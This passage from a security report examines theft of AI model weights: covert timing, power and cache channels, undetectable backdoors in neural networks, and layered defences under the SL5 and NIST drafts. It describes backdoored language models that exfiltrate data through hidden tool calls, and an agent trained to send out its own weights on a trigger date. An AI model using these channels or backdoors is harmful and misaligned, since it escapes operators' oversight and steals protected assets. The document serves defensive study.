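### Leaks through timing, power and caches

The physical signals that inspectors use can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from such signals. Others reconstructed users' text from a record of which parts of a mixture-of-experts model processed it. These are side channels, in which information leaks although nobody is sending it. In a covert channel, compromised software sends the information deliberately, as in Lampson's confinement problem. It could do so in several ways:

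- **Timing:** The server sends a packet immediately to signal 0, or a few milliseconds late to signal 1. The accomplice needs only a user account. Replaying the answers would not reveal this.
- **Power:** The software runs a heavy calculation to signal 1 and pauses to signal 0. The accomplice needs a meter on the same supply.
- **Shared cache:** A cache is a small, fast memory that several programs on a chip may share. The receiving program fills part of it with its own data. To signal 1, the sending program loads other data that pushes this out. The receiver then times how long it takes to read its data again, and a slow read means 1.

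#### Channel capacity

These channels are noisy, so the receiver misreads some signals, but the sender can compensate with repetition. If 10% of signals arrive wrong, sending each bit three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate to 2.8% but cuts the speed to a third. Better codes lose less speed. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that every noisy channel has a capacity, a maximum rate at which suitable codes can make errors as rare as the sender likes.

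For a channel that flips each binary signal with probability p, the capacity in bits per signal is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With p = 0.1, this is 0.53, so 100 signals a second carry about 53 bits a second. The table shows the effect of different error rates at that speed.

| Signals that arrive wrong | Capacity, bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
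| None | 100 | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 10% | 53 | 5 seconds | 4,800 years |
| 40% | 2.9 | 88 seconds | 87,000 years |
| 49% | 0.03 | 2.5 hours | 8.8 million years |

The rate of 100 signals a second is illustrative, not measured on a real server. A short message also needs a little more repetition than the formula implies, so a real code might take six or seven seconds to send the key at a 10% error rate.

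A channel's slowness can therefore protect the weights but not a key. But the 14-fold compression described earlier would reduce the time needed to leak the weights from 4,800 years to about 340. If 1,000 servers each leaked a different part of the compressed model at the same rate, the leak would take about four months.

No realistic limit on a covert channel keeps a 256-bit key secret for long, so the operator has to make a leaked key useless. The operator should keep the keys that decrypt backups off inference servers and also restrict access to the encrypted files, because a thief needs both the key and the files.

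### What it costs to close a channel

Noise makes each signal less reliable. Suppose a compromised server signals with 10-millisecond delays. If the gateway adds random delays that typically vary by about 20 milliseconds, the accomplice misreads about 40% of the signals. But the server can switch to 100-millisecond delays. To keep the error rate at 40%, the gateway must then add about ten times as much variation, and users would notice. Hiding changes in power use requires dummy calculations, which waste electricity and computing time. As the table shows, even a 49% error rate delays the theft of a key by only hours.

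Fixed timing takes away the server's control over when packets leave. The gateway could send each connected user one packet of a standard size every 100 milliseconds, with filler when no text is ready. Someone who observes only the encrypted traffic learns nothing from its timing. An accomplice with a user account can still tell filler from text, so the server can leak up to ten bits a second to the accomplice, enough to send a key in 26 seconds. The gateway could prevent this by holding every reply for the same length of time and then sending it all at once, but every user would wait as long as the slowest reply takes. Filler also uses bandwidth. If text is ready for only a quarter of the packets, the service sends four times as many as it needs.

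Physical separation keeps the receiver away from the signal. Programs on different chips can't use a shared cache, and a locked room also keeps out the equipment needed for memory-bus attacks. The main drawback is idle hardware, because a customer with a dedicated machine rarely uses all of it. Blocking radio emissions may require a Faraday cage, a large metal enclosure, and guards have to check that nobody carries out a storage device. A public service still has a timing channel, because it has to send replies to its users.

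Some of these countermeasures also interfere with monitoring. A battery or filter that hides changes in power use from a spy outside the building also hides them from an inspector's meter there. The inspector would need a meter inside the building, between that equipment and the accelerators, and its readings would need as much protection as the secrets they might reveal.

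## What correct execution does not show about a model

A server can pass every replay, attestation and power check and still run a harmful model. Three claims are easy to confuse:

1. The machine ran the stated computation.
2. The weights it used are the approved ones.
3. The model behaves acceptably.

Replay, Freivalds' test and zero-knowledge proofs support the first claim, and hashes, attestation reports and published commitments support the second. None of them is evidence for the third, which depends on what training put into the weights.

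*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, so that changing the last few digits of the requested amount turns a rejection into an approval. The company then sells the right digits to customers.

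Suppose a bank tests a loan model on past applications, finds it accurate and signs a hash of the weights. Its server loads weights that match the hash, and a verifier reruns every decision and gets identical results. A customer who would have been refused €20,000 can still get a loan by asking for €20,013. The server ran the signed weights correctly, but the model does not make loan decisions as the bank intended.

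### What the 2022 result proves

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains the model and produces a secret key, and the second uses that key to slightly alter any input so that the model's answer changes. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. What an inspector can find depends on whether they can read the model's weights or only send it inputs.

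Their first construction works on any classifier and hides the backdoor from an inspector who can only send inputs. The company treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature, and adds a circuit that overrides the model's answer when the signature is valid. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input where the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

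Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that an inspector who can read the weights will find the extra circuit. The inspector still can't produce an input that triggers it.

The second construction also hides the backdoor from an inspector with the weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for simple networks. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, called a random Fourier features model. Its first-layer weights g₁ to gₘ are random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the output weights w₁ to wₘ. The answer for an input x is the sign of

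w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

The company picks a secret vector k and draws the first-layer weights so that each product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to x then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so flips the answer. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 and gᵢ·k is 3.5, the cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81.

The weights look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know k. Telling the difference would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as the lattice problems behind much post-quantum cryptography. This holds even if the inspector also has the training data and the random numbers the company says it used. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of one-layer network, based on how hard it is to find a hidden, fully connected group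 of points in a random graph.

This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version, because anyone who obtains an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) add in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that a log of inputs might reveal the same offset in many of them.

Collins and colleagues built the backdoor with ordinary Python libraries, in a model with 64 input values and 1,200 random features. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key flipped 87% of predictions at first and over 99% after they changed one parameter, while a random key flipped about half. Six statistical tests found no sign of the backdoor. They stress that the dimensions they used were small and that the results are no evidence of cryptographic security.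 But the experiment shows that an attacker wouldn't need specialist software.

### From small networks to large models

A language model differs from these networks because training normally changes all its layers and its input is a sequence of tokens, to which nobody can add a small vector of numbers. The 2022 proof for inspectors who have the weights therefore doesn't apply to language models.

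The random-features backdoor is also less useful to an attacker than it seems. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better. The paper offers a different backdoor for deep networks that makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which an attacker could use to create false matches or hide real ones. Even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector detect this backdoor, but the network must have a fixed random first layer and meet other restrictions.

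Two other papers from 2026 deal with image classifiers used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a hidden pattern to a trained model and cover it with random noise. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They prove that an inspector can't tell the altered model from a noisy copy of the original. Eggen and colleagues object that training wouldn't naturally produce this noisy copy. A buyer who has the original's hash would detect the change immediately, so the attack mainly threatens people who receive only the altered version.

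| Backdoor | Models covered | What an inspector with the weights can find | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature circuit (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier | The circuit, but no input that triggers it | Proved, if one-way functions exist |
| Altered random weights (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Two types of network with one hidden layer | Nothing | Proved, if certain lattice or graph problems are hard |
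| Colliding inputs (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | Almost nothing | Proved, even against unlimited computing power |
| Pattern hidden in noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Trained image classifiers | Nothing that separates the model from a noisy copy of the original | Proved, if a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard |
| Amplified internal direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Trained image classifiers | Unknown | Conjectured; the defences they tested didn't remove it without ruining the model |

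*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows how to hide a backdoor in a language model produced by any training procedure that ends with obfuscation, a step that makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. Even models without a backdoor would have to contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models don't.

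Another theoretical result favours defenders when an attacker can add mislabelled examples to the training data but can't control the weights or random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through such labels can't have a cryptographically hidden trigger rule. If training can learn the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But the defender needs inputs already known to contain the trigger, and may have none until after an attack.

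A backdoor doesn't need cryptographic protection to cause harm. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a language model trained on pairs of conversations that differed in only two details. In one version, the system date was in 2026 and the model made an extra tool call that sent data out. The user got the same reply either way, so reading the replies wouldn't reveal the theft.

Scanners can find some of these simpler backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft tool detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be around 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models. For models trained to write insecure code, whose outputs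 vary more, the tool recovered a working trigger in most but not all of the six cases.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to disable one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands without checking them for germs. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs.

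Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 57. The program computes 20 + 57 = 77 and 30 − 57 = 73 (modulo 100), then 77 + 73 = 50. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right. An attacker who corrupted only the answer to 20 + 30 would gain almost nothing, because the program rarely receives those two inputs together.

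The 2024 paper extends this idea to models. If the true answers follow a roughly linear rule, the defender can estimate the answer for x from the model's answers at two random points on a line through x. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates, without giving x itself to the model. In the basic version, the possible error grows in proportion to the number of input variables. The paper also has proofs for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

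All of these proofs need a known mathematical relationship between the right answers to different inputs. Nobody has such a rule for essays or computer code, so the method doesn't yet apply to a general language model. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

Other defences are easier to apply but less certain to work. The 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise ruins the model's answers to ordinary inputs. An attacker can also defeat the averaging by corrupting the model's answers to every input near a chosen one.

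A defender could also try to remove a backdoor by training the model further. However, the 2022 paper shows how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. The defender would probably notice that such a network never learns. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments on ordinary classifiers, further training only sometimes weakened the backdoor.

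### What signatures, data records and training proofs add

Signing a model's weights takes only one hash and one signature. The signature shows that the holder of a particular key released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer trained the model honestly or examined it well. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, warns that small edits to a model's weights create risks that conventional provenance checks don't cover, and that companies may deploy a downloaded model without testing its behaviour.

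A record of the training data helps more after an incident than before one. If the trainer publishes a hash of the data before training, investigators can later confirm that they have the same data and search it for the examples that caused the problem. Nobody could read all of it beforehand, because a large model may learn from ten trillion tokens, which would take one person over 60,000 years at 300 tokens a minute without a break. The record doesn't prove that the trainer used this data and nothing else.

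A proof of training could fill that gap by showing that running a specified program on the recorded data produced these weights. Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself. Verde's method of comparing two providers' runs costs less, but it could still add hundreds of millions of dollars to a $100 million run.

A valid proof of correct execution can miss the random-features backdoor, because the company runs the correct program on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. An attacker could also tamper with these numbers through untrusted hardware. The AMD microcode flaw, for example, let researchers choose the output of a processor's random-number instruction.

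The client can prevent this by supplying the random numbers, or several servers can generate them jointly, much as Myst's chips generate a key. The joint method works if at least one server is honest. Both methods add little to the cost of training, so anyone who pays for a proof of training should use one of them.

If the random numbers are trusted and the training run is verified, an attacker can no longer edit the weights directly and has to work through the data or the training program. Kaneko's result then limits what an attacker can hide with mislabelled examples, but it doesn't cover inputs designed around a secret key. If the company also chooses the data and writes the program, the proof shows only that the company ran that program on that data, and either may include a backdoor.

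Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a hidden vector like their backdoor as proof of who trained a model. The trainer reveals the vector, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for it as for an input of all zeros. This establishes authorship because nobody else could efficiently find such a vector, but it applies only to the restricted networks in their proof. Revealing the vector gives everyone the backdoor, which the trainer can avoid by using a zero-knowledge proof instead.

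### When the trusted copy has the same flaw

If the approved weights contain a backdoor, the verifier's trusted copy contains it too, so replay shows no mismatch. The scheme in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* therefore excludes models that reveal their own weights as intended behaviour.

Suppose somebody has trained an agent with access to files to send out the weights file when the system date reaches a certain day. On that day, the server and the verifier's copy both produce the tool call that sends the file, so every token passes. Kimpson's power monitor failed in a similar way when its reference recording included training.

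Using a separately trained model as the reference doesn't solve the problem. Collins and colleagues found that two clean models trained with different random features disagreed so much on individual inputs that a direct comparison would have failed even though neither had a backdoor. Larger models may agree more often on simple questions, but they still word their answers differently. So a disagreement can't show whether either model is at fault, or which one.

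Test questions with known answers provide a reference that doesn't come from any model. They measure ordinary behaviour well, but they are unlikely to include a trigger that only the attacker knows.

Restrictions on what the model can reach don't need a reference. The gateway counts outgoing bytes whether or not the approved model would have sent them, and an agent without permission to read the weights file can't send it, whatever its training. These restrictions would stop or slow the theft in this example, but they wouldn't stop the bank's model from approving the wrong loans.

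## How much protection the layers give together

Operators normally combine several of these mechanisms, such as a sandbox around the software, replay of the answers and a limit on outgoing traffic. They usually estimate the combined protection by multiplying the layers' miss rates. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, the estimated miss rate for all three together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

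This calculation works only if the layers fail independently, so that an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose 5% of attacks exploit a flaw that all three layers share, such as a bug in a common library. Each layer could still miss 10% of attacks overall, if it missed that 5% and about 5.3% of the rest. The share of attacks that get past all three layers would then be 5% + 95% × 0.053³, or about 5.01%, which is 50 times the original estimate. An operator who tests one layer at a time would see no difference.

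Adding a fourth layer with the same flaw would leave the share of attacks that get past every layer at about 5%, while adding one that lacks the flaw and independently misses 10% of attacks would reduce it to about 0.5%.

Even the 5% figure holds only if attackers choose their methods without knowing about the shared flaw. An attacker who knows about it will use it every time and always succeed.

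### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method delivers its promised reliability only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption on a large scale in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

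Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs.

Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

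The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared mistakes appeared at both universities, so copying is an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people tend to go wrong in the same places.

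#### The later debate

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers' development process had been too casual. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults before testing. In their own study of six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which tested independence and rejected it too. Their answer is convincing because the UCLA team had published no figures on how often its programs failed together.

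Majority voting helped a lot in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Their average program failed about 700 times per million inputs. They report an average of about 40 for groups of three with majority voting. With independent failures, groups of the same programs would have averaged about one.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. The study used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

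Much of this threefold improvement came from two better programs outvoting one bad program, which caused more than half of all the individual failures. Most of the failing programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Using a different tool or language often didn't help. Among pairs of failing programs from different tools, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. An operator could cheaply ask three AI agents to write three versions of a gateway's rules, but multiplying their miss rates would probably underestimate how often all three fail together.

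Testing can't easily settle whether a particular set of layers is independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. A data centre has an easier target, but testers would still have to run about 3,000 attacks without a single success to show with 95% confidence that the layers jointly miss less than 0.1% of attacks. Those attacks would also have to resemble the ones a real enemy would choose.

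### Common causes in an AI data centre

AI data centres have many shared components that attackers can target. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, says that intense demand has left the hardware supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. The same type of GPU may run the model, sign the attestation reports and recompute the answers on the verifier.

Theft of the maker's firmware signing key could also defeat several layers at once. A GPU that accepts only firmware signed by its maker will reject an intruder's altered version, but someone who stole the key could sign a version that the GPU accepts. Firmware implements the chip's other protections, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, so an attacker who can change it can turn off memory isolation, attestation and encryption together. The thief could do this to every GPU that accepts the key.

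People and networks can be common causes too. Administrators reach the servers' management controllers through a separate management network. If one administrator's account works on every machine there, whoever steals it may gain control of the inference servers, the gateway and the logs.

| What the layers share | Layers that may fail together | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU supplier | GPU isolation, attestation, and replay on a verifier with the same GPUs | Different hardware for the verifier, and a gateway without a GPU |
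| One firmware signing key | Memory isolation, attestation and encryption on the accelerators | A traffic limit enforced by other equipment |
| One administrator | The hypervisor, the logs and the gateway's settings | Approval by two people, and separate accounts for the gateway and verifier |
| One management network | The firmware of the servers, gateway and verifier | A separate management network for the gateway and verifier |
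| One specification | Every filter that programmers write from it | A limit on bytes, which doesn't depend on what the data means |

Separating layers also has drawbacks. According to the NIST catalogue of controls on which Thiergart and colleagues base their standard, a wider mix of technology adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues ask for diverse suppliers only where feasible and for other precautions elsewhere.

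### Too many alarms

Layers that raise alarms also flag harmless traffic. If a service sends 10 million replies a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.01% of them, the security team receives 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, investigating them would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

Real attacks are rare, so most alarms will be false even if the detector is good. If ten replies a day carry stolen data and the detector catches nine of them, but raises more than 900 alarms in total, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. Staff who have dismissed thousands of false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

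A second check on the flagged replies can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it clears 99% of the innocent replies and confirms 90% of the bad ones. About ten false alarms and eight real ones then remain each day, few enough for people to investigate properly. However, the two checks together catch only 81% of the bad replies, compared with 90% for the first check alone.

The benefit depends on the checks making different mistakes. If both rerun replies on the same type of GPU, they may flag the same harmless rounding differences. The last row of the table assumes that the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms.

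| Checks | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks | 10 | 8.1 | 45% |
| Two checks that share half their false alarms | 505 | 8.1 | 1.6% |

The team can also look for accounts with several alarms. If 1,000 false alarms a day fell at random on a million equally active accounts, some account would get three in one day about once every 16 years. A thief who used one account would stand out. But a thief can spread the work over many accounts, and some honest users will set off more false alarms than others because they send more requests or stranger ones.

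Thiergart and colleagues require people to review incoming data that a detector has flagged as malicious, but allow an operator with too many alarms to review only a sample. Sampling is reasonable for training data, because the unreviewed data can stay in quarantine, but it works less well for replies to users, who are waiting for an answer.

### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues' final safeguard against theft of the weights is a physical limit on outgoing traffic, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing an attack. Version 0.1 of their standard, dated March 2026, is a partial draft that focuses on measures companies must plan years ahead. It is mainly meant for an AI company whose models are close to automating the company's own research. The expected attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

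The design combines these barriers:

- **Accelerators that protect themselves.** As in Ascend-CC, data stays encrypted until it is inside the accelerator, which controls the server's access to its memory.
- **Weight enclaves.** Machines with direct access to the weights sit on a separate network within a single building. They run only approved, signed software.
- **A physical bandwidth limit.** Hardware restricts how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives.
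- **An air gap.** The enclaves belong to a wider company network with no connection to outside networks. Researchers work on this wider network, and AI models run experiments there.
- **Two encryptors.** Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. An attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to break the other.
- **Physical security.** The rooms and the enclaves' racks block radio emissions, and two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the protected area.

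The bandwidth limit is largely independent of the protections on the accelerator, so an attacker with the maker's signing key could turn off all of those protections and still face the limit and the air gap. The encrypted drives are a weaker point because they are a permitted way around the limit. The standard requires two people to authorise operations on the weights, including at least one from the most heavily vetted group of staff, so the protection depends on an attacker being unable to recruit or deceive both.

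The limit on outgoing data protects only large files. Thiergart and colleagues say that a company needs other controls if the weights aren't much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave. Their standard also covers research and software, which can be far smaller than weights. At 10 kB per second, 10 MB of code would get out in under 17 minutes, so its secrecy depends on the air gap and the staff. The limit also can't prevent sabotage.

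#### What works today

| Part of the design | Current position |
|---|---|
| Air gap, enclaves and approved software | Possible with existing equipment |
| Physical bandwidth limit | Possible now, but the standard doesn't yet set a figure |
| Two encryptors | Governments already use such devices; their safety over long distances against a state is uncertain |
| Shielded rooms and racks | Government specifications exist, but construction needs long planning |
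| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the CPU's TEE instead; Ascend-CC is a research example |
| Tamper protection around computing cores and memory | Needs new hardware; commercial designs exclude physical attacks |
| Reliable detection of poisoned data | An unsolved research problem |

Requiring signed code doesn't fully protect an accelerator, because a compromised server could run approved operations in a harmful order. It might decrypt the weights with one operation and then copy them to readable memory with another. The accelerator's firmware could check the order, as Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, programmers could merge the operations into larger programs and verify that each program leaks nothing, even in combination with the others. This second approach needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software more complex.

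Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level of security within six months of deciding to. New chip features take years to develop, so companies have to negotiate them with manufacturers well before then. Ascend-CC changed an existing chip's firmware and software, which suggests that some features could arrive sooner. But a company can't make such changes itself if the chip accepts only the manufacturer's firmware.

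### The NIST draft

NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, analyses the threats and makes basic recommendations. NIST plans to base later guidelines on it.

| | SL5, version 0.1 | SP 800-239 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Specific requirements | Threat analysis and basic recommendations |
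| Outside connections | None | A gateway for users, with air gaps in some cases |
| Limit on outgoing data | Required for weight enclaves | An option for some high-security sites |
| Building and staff | Detailed requirements | Outside its scope |
| Hardware suppliers | Inspection, testing and contract requirements | Describes the threats but leaves supply-chain operations to other work |

A company with a public chatbot can't run it on an SL5 network, because the network has no outside connection. The NIST draft fits such a company better because it covers customers who share hardware, users who try to copy a model by querying it, and floods of requests that stop the service. But it doesn't specify how strong each protection should be.

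Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust", which means assuming intruders are already inside and checking every request. They also recommend confidential computing, which they say isolates data even from the data centre's operator. This claim goes further than those of Intel and AMD, which both exclude physical attacks.

### Cost, speed and feasibility

Thiergart and colleagues give no cost estimate for SL5, so nobody can yet compare its price with the value of the weights. Shielded buildings, special hardware and staff vetting will all be expensive. Repairs may be too, since a technician who enters the protected area under SL5 needs the highest clearance or a constant escort, and hardware in large AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson.

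The SL5 team argues for spending the money early because a company can't add these protections at short notice. They also expect models that automate research to be worth more for a company's own work than for sale to customers. The argument is reasonable for a company close to having such a model, but weaker for one that isn't, because much of the spending comes years before the company knows whether it will need this level of security.

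The restrictions would also slow research. The standard bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, where all work that needs direct access to the weights takes place. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would have to get each new program tested and signed before running it. Thiergart and colleagues reply that the wider network still allows quick experiments with unreviewed code in confined environments. The protected model could also send out a short plan for a less capable model to carry out, which would use little of the permitted bandwidth. These measures help with many experiments, but not with those that need direct access to the weights.

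Training one model across several sites is harder still. Guo and Tomlinson report that Microsoft connects data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables for this purpose. SL5 would forbid direct network links between enclaves, so large transfers would have to travel on drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible. They speculate that sites could exchange updates by drive once a day, whereas a large training run normally exchanges results about once a second. They ask for better ideas and say that new evidence could change the requirement.

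The team is equally open about not knowing whether the whole design is feasible. Private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as a government can, so SL5 may need government help. Suitable accelerators may not be available in time. The company's own security chief would certify the buildings, and the team doesn't know how much assurance that gives. The team presents the draft as a way to start the slowest work while others help answer these questions.

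A company can use the rest of the design before new accelerators are available. Enclaves, a bandwidth limit and an air gap would make it much harder for a remote attacker to steal the weights from today's GPUs. They would offer less protection against an insider who carries the weights out on a drive, and they wouldn't detect a chip that returns wrong answers.
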